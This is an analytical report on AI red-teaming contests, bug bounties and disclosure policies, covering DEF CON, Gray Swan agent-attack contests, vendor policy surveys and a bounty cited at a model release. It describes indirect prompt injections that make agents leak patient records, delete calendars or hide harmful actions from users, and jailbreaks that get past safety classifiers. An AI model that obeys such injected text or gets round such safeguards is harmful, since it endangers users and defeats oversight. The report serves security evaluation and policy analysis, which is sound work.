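Held-out data lose their value if people can keep submitting guesses until one fits by luck. Participants therefore learn only whether the software has accepted their submission, and the software limits how many it will accept. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this procedure is very unlikely to accept a worthless submission or reject a valuable one. Their guarantee requires 65 ln(2U/δ)/ε³ held-out examples, where U is the number of submissions, δ is the tolerated chance of an error and ε is the smallest improvement the procedure must detect. For 1,000 submissions, a 5% chance of error and an improvement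 of one percentage point, this gives a worst-case figure of about 690 million examples. In their experiments, they held out a fifth of each dataset, and the datasets contained between 22,000 and 197,000 records.

The method also has trouble with small groups, much as Twitter's rubric did. To detect improvements of one percentage point, the software accepts a submission if the measured overall improvement is at least 0.75 points. A fix that cut a group's error rate by 15 points would qualify only if the group made up at least 5% of cases. A fix for a group that made up less than 0.75% of cases could never qualify, even if it cut the group's error rate from 100% to zero.

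Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that the software can evaluate submissions only with the data that the developer has collected. If the museum's records contain hardly any rural schools, or omit the bus timetable that explains their cancellations, participants cannot prove that a better model is possible. The method would also be hard to apply to a chatbot, because there is often no agreed right answer to compare its replies with.

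When valid submissions stop, either the model is close to the best possible for those data or nobody who tried could show otherwise. An unclaimed reward is ambiguous in the same way, but here a program has at least judged every failed attempt by the same rule. In a trial with 83 students in 36 teams, those who combined automated searches with their own analysis did better than those who relied on automation alone.

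### DEF CON: from bad answers to contradicted claims

Organisers ran two large public tests of language models at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas, and changed what counted as success for the second test.

The 2023 event drew more than 2,000 people over three days to attack eight chatbots from companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Michigan Public (2023). One student got a chatbot to reveal a credit card number. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* puts attendance at 2,200 and reports that contestants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, with a graphics card as the prize. If everyone used a full session, they spent about 1,800 hours, or 230 hours per chatbot. Spread evenly, that would be only 11 hours per task on each chatbot, much of it spent by people trying this for the first time.

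The organisers wanted a large crowd for reasons besides the number of hours. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* quotes their argument that social harms are hard to define without context, and that a larger public can supply more of that context. But the contest rewarded single examples of bad behaviour, as AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* explains, and one bad answer from a language model is not enough to establish a flaw.

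For the 2024 event, AI Village, which hosts AI events at DEF CON, asked for reports of flaws. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the contest, which targeted OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, along with a safety filter called WildGuard. The organisers wrote a model card, a document that states what a model is for and how well it works. Participants had to show that the system's behaviour contradicted the card, and a panel that included members of OLMo's safety programme judged their evidence. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, participants had to prove that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs.

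Suppose the museum's model card claims that its chatbot reveals a quiz answer in no more than 1% of attempts of a certain kind. At a 1% rate, a tester who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one leak, so one leak does not contradict the card. Five leaks would be strong evidence against the claim, because the chance of five or more is only about 0.3%. This reasoning fails if the tester made 1,000 attempts and reported only the 100 that included the leaks. The DEF CON system prevented selective reporting by recording every prompt and answer.

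The 495 participants prepared 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review, usually because they gave an example of a known kind of failure without showing that it was systematic. According to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, the organisers raised the main bounty tenfold after half a day, to $500, and added a $50 award for a single prompt that contradicted the card. The small award kept people interested but also brought in many jailbreaks, which participants could mass-produce. At the end of the first day the panel stopped paying $50 for them.

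One security engineer began by submitting individual jailbreaks and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. The $50 awards helped, but he was frustrated again when jailbreaks stopped qualifying for them. After several discussions with the panel, he learned to show general failures. He finished with $2,350, including two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues doubt he would have persisted without the early $50 payments. They recommend that developers pay mainly for systematic flaws but give limited recognition to single examples.

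Another participant, a policy researcher, noticed that the model card seemed to endorse all common uses, including legal advice. The researcher showed that OLMo readily gave such advice and sometimes made it up. The panel paid for the report and changed the card to rule out legal advice. That made the documentation more accurate, but OLMo would still have answered the same questions the same way. A developer can therefore restore product integrity by repairing the product or by withdrawing the claim, and a published count of "resolved" flaws should list repairs and withdrawn claims separately.

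The panel also discovered a problem with the event's own set-up, but only while processing reports. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo to refuse, whereas the panel had expected it to insert a refusal automatically. This made jailbreaks easier, so some of the accepted reports reflected how the organisers had connected the two components. A product's model card has to describe the whole system that people use.

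McGregor and colleagues found that each report needed something like a small peer review, so the panel used quick checks first and fully reviewed only the reports that passed. Some judgements needed lawyers or other specialists. They suggest that a developer with nobody qualified to judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use. The payments are weak evidence of how accurate OLMo's normal documentation was, because the organisers had deliberately filled the card with claims that no model could meet.

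### Attacks on AI agents

An AI agent uses tools to carry out tasks, such as answering email or editing a company's code, so a successful attack can make it take harmful actions as well as produce harmful text. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a month-long contest to attack such agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. The contest used 22 language models, several of them not yet released, in 44 simulated scenarios. Participants tried, for example, to make an agent acting as a medical clerk disclose another patient's records, or one acting as a scheduling assistant delete a user's calendar.

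Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed at least once in every scenario. Indirect prompt injections, which are hidden in material the agent reads, had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks by the user.

Programs and panels of three AI judges decided most results within moments. A participant who disagreed could appeal to a stronger AI model and then to people at the UK institute, which took the final decision away from the developers. The automatic judges made mistakes. One participant had to make an agent speak French against its instructions, and passed by getting it to repeat a single French word. Another had to make an agent knowingly overcharge for insulin, but passed by convincing it that the price was legitimate. The total of 62,000 therefore includes some attacks that did not meet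 the criteria.

Prizes also affected the count. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* lists $171,800 in rewards, much of it for breaking as many combinations of model and scenario as possible. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, one person could in principle score 968 times, so anyone who found an attack that worked widely had a good reason to try it on every combination. Gray Swan also set aside $10,000 for examples of safeguards that blocked too much, causing agents to refuse harmless requests.

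*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a three-week contest on indirect prompt injection that Gray Swan held in late 2025. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final message to the user.

| | March–April 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
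| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per success | About $2.80 | About $4.60 |

Judging by the prize money per success, each one was a small finding compared with the universal jailbreaks for which Anthropic and OpenAI offer tens of thousands of dollars.

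Participants in the late 2025 contest broke every model, but some much more often than others. They broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8.5% of attempts and in all 37 scenarios. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, and most models faced between 130 and 160 people, so unequal effort probably doesn't explain the gap. Some sponsors had their own models in the contest, which makes the anonymity and automatic judging more important.

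For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. If participants had been using up a limited stock of attacks, successes should have become rarer. Nothing in the data suggests that another week would have produced few new ones.

### Attacks that work on several models

After both contests, researchers replayed successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had succeeded against the stronger models in 2025 tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. With only small changes, one attack template succeeded in 58% of scenarios on one Google model and in 45% to 50% on two others.

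Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 attacks from the late 2025 contest. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. They also found 63 nearly identical attacks from one participant that together covered 21 scenarios and nine models.

These results weaken the evidence from a developer's own bounty. Its testers may find nothing in a month, and then somebody may find an attack on a rival's model that also works on the developer's product. That discovery would not count towards the developer's testing hours, and the developer might not hear of it.

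A developer could guard against this by replaying attacks used on other models before release, but it would have trouble getting the best ones. Gray Swan gives each company the attacks on that company's models and on openly available ones, but shares the complete collection only with the British and American government institutes. It offers to test models against its full benchmark on request. This testing would be a cheap addition to a pre-release bounty, though it covers only attacks that people have already found.

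### The 2026 relaunch

Gray Swan repeated its contest on indirect prompt injection several times in 2026, according to the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). On 20 October it relaunched its contest platform with its largest competition so far. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports a prize pool of $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. Reflection describes the competition as a three-week bug bounty on production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. The earlier contests relied largely on simulated tools, so this one is closer to testing what customers use.

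Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that when the platform opened in September 2024, clever participants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. Developers have since made their models much more robust, and attacks on agents take more technical skill to set up. He thinks fewer people are now both able and willing to do the work. The platform's online community has stayed at about 15,000, but only because Gray Swan has worked to keep it engaged. If the number of capable testers is falling, the same prize money may buy a weaker search each year, and people could mistake a drop in successful attacks for an improvement in the models.

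Gray Swan's contest rules require a person to operate each AI agent under test. The company bars anyone who ignores an agent that does things it shouldn't. It also runs private contests for developers, in which vetted testers sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without safeguards.

### What open contests can show that invited trials cannot

An invited trial usually tests one developer's system with questions and rules that the developer has chosen, so its result is hard to compare with those of other trials. A contest in which the same people attack many anonymous models under the same rules can show that one model resists attacks much better than another. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, argues that such comparisons can inform users about the risks of models they might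 adopt. Only a test of several developers' models can reveal that they share a weakness.

Open entry also brings in people whom a developer would be unlikely to invite. The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, and some of the successful entrants in Twitter's contest had no expertise in machine learning. In Anthropic's public challenge, only four people among hundreds succeeded. A developer that chooses testers by their credentials could easily leave out the few who would succeed.

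Invited trials still have advantages. A developer can explain its safeguards to a small group, give them months, and let them work on subjects too dangerous for a public contest. Anthropic's public challenge did cover chemical weapons, but most of the open contests have used tasks such as deleting a calendar or buying a prohibited item. A good result on those tasks would be little evidence that a product's safeguards hold against requests about biological weapons.

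### Why successes do not measure how common a flaw is

About 3% of attempts succeeded in both of Gray Swan's 2025 contests. These similar rates don't show whether agents became safer in between, because the second contest used newer models and different scenarios, and its attackers usually had to hide what they had done. The success rate also depends on the denominator. The 8,648 successes in the second contest were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the attempts that participants chose to submit for judging. In the first contest, the published average success rate was 12.7%, almost four times the share of attempts that succeeded, apparently because it was based on user sessions.

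The figure also depends on when a model enters and how skilled the participants are. OpenAI's o3 joined the first contest late, after participants had learned which attacks worked, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the attack success rate against it. In the second contest, a few skilled participants produced a large share of the successes, so the totals would have been lower if one of them had not taken part, even with the same models.

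Contestants also have advantages that ordinary users and most attackers never have. In the second contest, they could read the conversation before writing their attack, and they knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their attack success rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable an agent is to a single attack of this kind, and warn against using them to measure security in real deployment.

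The rates can also mislead in the other direction. The 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 includes all the failed experiments that came before a working attack. But when Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally beaten, at least half worked again.

Suppose the museum's email assistant reads 100,000 messages a year and one in 10,000 contains an attack, for a total of ten attacks. At a success rate of 0.5%, the museum would expect one incident every 20 years. If the attackers all copy a method that works half the time, it should expect five incidents a year. If attacks also become more common, at one message in 100, it should expect 500. The contest result is the same in all three cases, because a contest cannot measure how many people will attack the museum or which methods they will use.

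Some flaws appear in ordinary use, without an attacker. Lawyers have submitted court papers citing cases that a chatbot had invented, and Twitter's model cropped ordinary photos unfairly. To find out how often such flaws appear, a developer has to test a random sample of ordinary use, as in the museum's check of 300 visitor questions. A contest can help the developer decide what to look for in the sample.

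## What company policies accept, pay for and let testers publish

A public contest lasts a few days or weeks. At other times, an outsider who finds a flaw depends on the developer's policy, which determines what kinds of flaws the developer accepts, what it pays and when the finder may publish. If the policy excludes a kind of flaw, the developer can truthfully say it received no valid reports of that kind, however common such flaws are.

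### A survey of 264 vendors

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) covers 264 companies that sell products with substantial AI capabilities, taken from the research firm Gartner's lists for nine kinds of AI product. The lists include the largest developers, such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, but the results may not hold for small firms that add another company's model to their own product.

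For each company, the researchers searched the main bounty platforms, a directory of security contacts and the web, and checked the company's own site. They found no way to report a flaw to 96 companies (36%). They may have missed a few channels, but a tester would probably have missed them too. Another 40% ran a bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the remaining 21 companies gave little more than a contact address.

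That left 168 policies, which Piao and colleagues divided into 15 standard parts, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour. Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws, or 18% of all the vendors and 29% of those with a reporting channel. The researchers took 422 passages about AI from these policies and labelled each by theme. To check the labels, two of them independently labelled the same 100 passages. Their agreement was strong, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

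### Which flaws are in scope

The study's best-known percentages have much smaller denominators than 264. Each is a share of the times policies listed a type of AI flaw as in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its secrets) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
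| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

If one more company had accepted jailbreaks instead of excluding them, the share accepting them would have risen from 27% to 36%. Piao and colleagues also report 17% for hallucination, apparently because they divided the one acceptance by the six exclusions. Of all 264 vendors, about 4% expressly accepted prompt injections and about 1% jailbreaks. More may accept them in practice. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, did not mention AI flaws in its policy but had fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run their own code.

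Vendors were most likely to accept a flaw when their policies defined it by the security rule it broke. If someone tricked a museum's chatbot into revealing visitors' home addresses, most vendors would treat that as a data leak, whether the attacker used a prompt injection or a fault in the database. Many would reject a report that someone had gotten the same chatbot to insult visitors.

Only 33 bounty programs published what they would pay for AI flaws. Twenty offered the same rates as for other bugs, nine offered more than for most conventional bugs of similar severity, and four offered less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the most serious conventional bug.

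### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. They call 46 "proactive" because these vendors explain how to report AI flaws. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encourage such reports and usually define the flaws they want or give examples. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, add AI products or types of flaw to their existing lists. The other eight, including OpenAI at the time, sent AI problems to a separate channel that paid nothing.

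The 115 "silent" vendors had a policy or contact address but had not updated it for AI. Of these, 49 used a platform such as HackerOne, whose forms let testers select an AI flaw even though the vendor had not decided whether to accept such flaws.

The 103 "restrictive" vendors are a less coherent group, because 96 of them have no reporting channel and only seven refused reports about AI. One of those seven, the bank Nubank, described its refusal as temporary. The counts also don't quite match, since 46 proactive vendors and seven refusals make 53 companies that mention AI, five more than the 48 in the main sample.

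Individual classifications go out of date quickly. The survey covers policies up to August 2025, and OpenAI has since begun paying for some of the reports it used to send to the unpaid channel.

### Policies and reported harms

To see whether policies cover the harms people report, Piao and colleagues examined 320 incidents involving the surveyed vendors. They took these from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents, and misinformation another 15%. Only 5% of the vendors accepted reports of these problems. Attacks, security weaknesses and lack of robustness, which policies cover better, made up 29% of the incidents.

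The database relies on press reports and public submissions, so it probably contains too many newsworthy failures and too few security flaws, which companies often repair quietly. Some incidents also involve no flaw that a tester could report, such as someone using a working image generator to deceive people. The comparison is therefore a poor measure of how much harm policies miss, but it suggests that a clean bounty result usually doesn't cover the failures that the public hears about most.

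Policies also tend to lag behind research. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but Piao and colleagues found no vendor that expressly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

### Where the largest developers draw the line

OpenAI launched its public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026 to take reports of harms that its security bounty doesn't cover. It accepts three main kinds of report. The first concerns AI agents, for example when an attacker's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak private data. The second covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, including information about its models' reasoning. The third covers ways around account controls, such as evading a ban. Reports of the last two kinds protect OpenAI at least as much as its users.

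Google's AI bounty pays up to $20,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its highest priorities are attacks that make a Google AI product take a harmful action or leak a user's sensitive data. It also covers the theft of model parameters and attacks that plant instructions in another user's AI system, for example through a calendar invitation. Rewards depend on the product, so a flaw in Google Search earns more than the same flaw in the research tool NotebookLM. Google does not pay for jailbreaks or hallucinations.

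Both companies care a lot about whether an attack has a victim other than the person typing. If the museum adopted similar rules for its email assistant, it would pay a tester who showed that hidden text in a message could make the assistant forward a curator's private emails. It would not pay a tester who got the assistant to explain how to disable the museum's alarms, although the museum might care more about that.

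Anthropic's security bounty policy, published in May 2026, excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and gives an email address for reporting them. A separate bounty pays up to $35,000 for universal jailbreaks on biological threats, but only to applicants Anthropic has accepted. In July, Anthropic also invited security researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 for review, but did not mention a reward.

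Under the security bounty, Anthropic can also choose to pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a risk in its documentation. As with the corrected model card at DEF CON, the product stays the same.

### Why companies exclude jailbreaks

Piao and colleagues quote Google's explanation that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing every jailbreak may be impossible. OpenAI argues, as it did for its first bounty, that it cannot directly fix problems with a model. Meta excludes problems that testers cannot reproduce consistently. The most common reasons for excluding AI flaws of any kind were that the flaw had no demonstrable impact (eight vendors) and that the model was behaving as expected (seven).

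The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session is sound for a rude poem, but not for an answer that would help someone make a weapon, because the victims are outside the session. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it runs private bounties for biological jailbreaks. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that OpenAI's and Google's public programmes should also accept reports of jailbreaks that produce dangerous information.

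Piao and colleagues compare language models to spell-checkers, which nobody expects to stop correcting the grammar of an abusive letter. By that comparison, which favours the companies, it may be unreasonable to treat every harmful use of a model as a flaw in the product. The comparison works for insults but much less well for harmful instructions, because a language model can supply knowledge that the user lacks, while a spell-checker only tidies what the user has written.

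Piao and colleagues are more critical of the argument that companies cannot fix jailbreaks, and suggest that making it amounts to admitting that vendors ship products they can never fully repair. Companies can still improve the safeguards around a model, as Anthropic did when it retrained its classifiers on old attacks. Because jailbreaks are hard to fix, companies can reasonably decline to pay for every variant of an attack, but jailbreaks still belong in the record because customers need to know about a serious flaw that the developer cannot repair.

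The Forum post objects to OpenAI's rule that a prompt injection must work at least half the time. It argues that some flaws could do substantial damage even if they worked only once, and suggests that a single success might be enough for a reward. This seems too generous as a general rule, because when the DEF CON organisers paid for single examples, participants mass-produced them. A company could instead set a lower threshold for more dangerous outcomes, so that a 5% success rate would be enough for an attack that empties a bank account but not for one that makes a chatbot swear.

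The post also criticises how little outsiders can learn about OpenAI's decisions. At the time of writing, the Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded six vulnerabilities, and its average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The author thought the most likely explanation was that OpenAI's systems were already robust, but suggested that too few people might have known about the programme, or that OpenAI might have interpreted its rules narrowly to save money. The post dates the programme to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it, so the six vulnerabilities may include some reported in an earlier phase.

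Six rewards fit all of these explanations. The author wants companies to publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, with reasons. Publishing the number of reports received would also help. If OpenAI had received ten reports, the problem would probably be a lack of testers. If it had received a thousand and rejected nearly all of them, outsiders would want to see the reasons for the rejections.

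### Sending one report to several companies

A tester whose jailbreak works on several models has to report it to each developer separately. Longpre and colleagues, who propose a reporting system called FLARE-AI, compared 12 existing systems run by developers, security organisations and public databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations. The reporting forms have between seven and 53 fields. Many AI researchers did not know which channels existed.

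The figure of nine offers jailbreak testers little reassurance. The comparison used Anthropic's form for security vulnerabilities, but the company's jailbreak bounty has far stricter rules on publication. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw.

FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, FLARE-AI directs the tester to the proper authorities, since even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise it shows only the questions that fit the case, six of which are compulsory. The tester names the affected models, and the system suggests developers, security agencies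 and incident databases to notify. It then sends the same report to all the recipients the tester chooses, in a format their software can read. Testers can also download the report and send it themselves, and by default FLARE-AI keeps no copy.

Security researchers helped improve the form by trying prototypes of it on real flaws they had found earlier. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. Several organisations have promised to connect to the system, but developers can still ignore the reports they receive.

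Such a system would also help when one company builds on another's model. A visitor who jailbreaks the museum's chatbot may not know which company supplied the model, and the museum may be unable to fix the flaw. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies in the museum's position either forward such reports or tell people which model they use and where to report its flaws. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others that Piao and colleagues cite, had already called for passing reports along the supply chain.

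Confidentiality rules can keep testers from warning other companies about vulnerabilities that also affect their products. Anthropic's security bounty lets researchers report similar vulnerabilities to other companies, and Anthropic asked them to do so under the previous policy. But the disclosure ban in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty has no such exception. A participant whose jailbreak also worked on an OpenAI model would apparently need Anthropic's permission before warning OpenAI.

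### What testers may say in public

Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty may tell people that the programme exists and that they are taking part. They need permission to reveal anything else about it, including the test questions and any information about the classifiers or models. Anthropic has an indefinite right to publish whatever they submit.

Anthropic's confidentiality agreement bars participants from publishing their jailbreaks or the test questions, and apparently even from revealing that they submitted a jailbreak. Keeping the biological questions secret is reasonable, but the agreement also prevents testers from disputing Anthropic's results in general terms. If Anthropic announced that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a participant who believed theirs had been wrongly rejected could not say so publicly. OpenAI's biology bounties also require a confidentiality agreement.

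Keeping a flaw confidential can lower its official severity. Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks adds up scores for four factors, one of which is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score for that factor, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. This makes sense for deciding what to repair first, since attackers are more likely to use a public method, but it is less suitable for judging product integrity, because the same weakness could be rated less severe until it became public. Anthropic can raise a final rating above the calculated one, which could correct for this.

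### Deadlines for disclosure

In ordinary software security, researchers can put some pressure on a slow company by setting a deadline for publication. Google moved up its fix for the Pixel lock screen after the researcher who found the flaw set a date for going public. In its security bounty policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation. It promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. It sets no deadline of its own for allowing publication, though it tells researchers to follow HackerOne's disclosure guidelines.

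Anthropic is stricter with other companies. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the standard wait before disclosure from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. According to Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*, these limits apply to flaws that Anthropic reports to others from 1 January 2027, not to flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic.

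The difference is partly justified, since repairs to a model are often incomplete and publishing a jailbreak could help attackers. But if testers must wait for a complete repair, they may never be able to publish. A company could let them publish the type of flaw, its severity and the date of the report after a fixed time, while keeping the attack secret.

Many companies give testers no guidance on publication. In the survey by Piao and colleagues, 56% of the policies that mentioned AI and 50% of the others had a section on disclosure. About 87 of the 264 companies surveyed, or a third, had such a section.

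### Lawsuits and suspended accounts

Developers' terms of service often forbid attacks that testers need to try, so people who test a product without joining a bounty could lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that researchers outside the leading institutions feared losing their accounts, which had already happened to some people. They also worried about their chances of getting a job at the companies they tested. Such fears can keep findings out of public view even when no agreement forbids publication.

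A safe harbour is a promise not to punish testers who act in good faith within the rules. Longpre and others proposed one for AI in a 2024 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. Companies would commit to protecting independent research even when it exposed them to criticism, and researchers would agree to protect users' privacy and avoid harm. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support that March, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

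Researchers who study conventional software already had some protection. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says that this policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research. Someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias, for example, may not be doing security research in the usual sense.

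HackerOne (2026) introduced a safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action over it, and grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. They also promise to support a researcher if a third party makes a legal claim over authorised work. These promises cover only AI systems that the company owns or controls. If the museum adopted the safe harbour, its model supplier would not be bound and could still suspend a tester's account.

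Companies can choose whether to adopt this safe harbour, and the field for it was blank in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 policy. Anthropic separately promises not to take legal action against researchers who, in its "sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow its rules. The promise does not mention account suspensions, and it is unclear whether it covers someone who finds a jailbreak, since jailbreaks are outside the policy's scope. OpenAI's security bounty rules were clearer on this point in 2024, because they extended the company's safe harbour to research on model problems that it would not pay for.

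Safe harbour clauses are still uncommon. In the survey, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI had one, compared with 18% of the others, or about 54 of the 264 companies in total. Even a good clause may not protect a tester who wants to contradict the developer. Anthropic's clause covers people who follow its policy when disclosing flaws, so a researcher who published without the company's written confirmation could lose that protection.

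## The bounty result cited at the release of Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, it cited an external bug bounty as evidence that the model's safeguards were strong. Anthropic wrote in the launch post that the bounty "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on the model after researchers at Amazon reported a way past its safeguards, and Anthropic took it offline for everyone. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a stricter classifier. The bounty claim was apparently still true, but people disagreed sharply about whether the safeguards had failed.

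### The product and its safeguards

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Those organisations get it with some safeguards removed. Fable 5 comes with classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier triggers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead and the user sees a notice.

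The cyber classifiers use the same two-stage design as the most recent system in Anthropic's earlier trials, with a simple check on the model's internal activity followed by a separate AI model. Anthropic set them cautiously, and in its early data they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. They flagged 407 of 410 runs on one standard test of hacking ability, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the long testing report released with the model. Such tests don't involve people trying to evade the classifiers, so Anthropic needed other evidence about attackers.

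### What the 1,000 hours covered

Anthropic ran the bounty with Gray Swan, the security company behind the contests on AI agents, and split it into a public and a private competition. Nearly all the testing took place in the public competition, where people attacked Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5. Anthropic had given Opus 4.8 the same second-stage classifier as Fable 5 and a first-stage check trained on the same data. It describes the two models' defences as similar but not identical, because the first stage has to be built separately for each model.

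Testers had to get the model to carry out offensive tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability, writing ransomware or breaking into a target system. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would be due to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. Testers could write the system prompt and use other tools, including other AI models, as long as the model under attack did the key intellectual work.

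By 5 June the public competition had received about 100,000 attempts. Anthropic believes this corresponds to "on the order of 1,000 hours of effort", but does not explain the conversion. The launch post's "over 1,000 hours" sounds more exact than this estimate. At the rate of Anthropic's earlier bounty on its production-grade classifiers (also cited by the Washington think tank CNAS, 2026), 100,000 attempts would take about 860 hours. Anthropic's estimate is therefore reasonable, but nobody seems to have measured the hours.

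Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic defines as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once. The public competition produced two task-specific jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks. The launch post's sentence about the bounty leaves out these two jailbreaks and the fact that most testers were attacking another model. The system card available that day included both facts.

The private competition targeted Fable 5 itself and received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. If each submission took as long as an attempt in the public competition, this was about 20 hours of work. If testers made four attempts for each one they submitted, as they did in Gray Swan's contest of late 2025, it was about 80 hours. By the rule of three, 80 hours of searching without a success rules out only jailbreaks that these testers would have found in about 27 hours or less on average. The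 bounties therefore provided much less evidence about the actual product than about its stand-in.

Anthropic itself lists several limitations of the result. Testers had no direct programming access to the model, so they could not run highly automated attacks. They also could not rewind a conversation after the classifiers blocked it. Identity checks and a short schedule reduced the number of attempts on Fable 5. The private competition was so hard that Anthropic continued it by paying testers by the hour to keep them interested.

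Rewinding may matter a lot. Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind or restart, and it had up to 400 turns to complete one short task. It completed 5% of the tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7, both with their ordinary safeguards. Anthropic attributes the 5% on Fable 5 to tasks that were simple and had legitimate uses. The comparison is good evidence that the new safeguards were stronger than the old ones, at least against this attacker.

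The system card's account of the bounty omits the number of testers, the rewards, the starting date and the number of tasks, and it sets no threshold for "most" tasks. In Anthropic's biological bounties, by contrast, readers could see that a jailbreak had cleared six questions out of ten. Without the size of the reward, readers cannot apply Schechter's argument about what an unclaimed reward is worth.

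### What other testers found

Anthropic also gave the safeguards to outside specialists, who worked without some of the bounty's restrictions.

| Testers | System attacked | Reported effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two task-specific jailbreaks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 with its launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | A jailbreak for single questions, with partial success on longer tasks |
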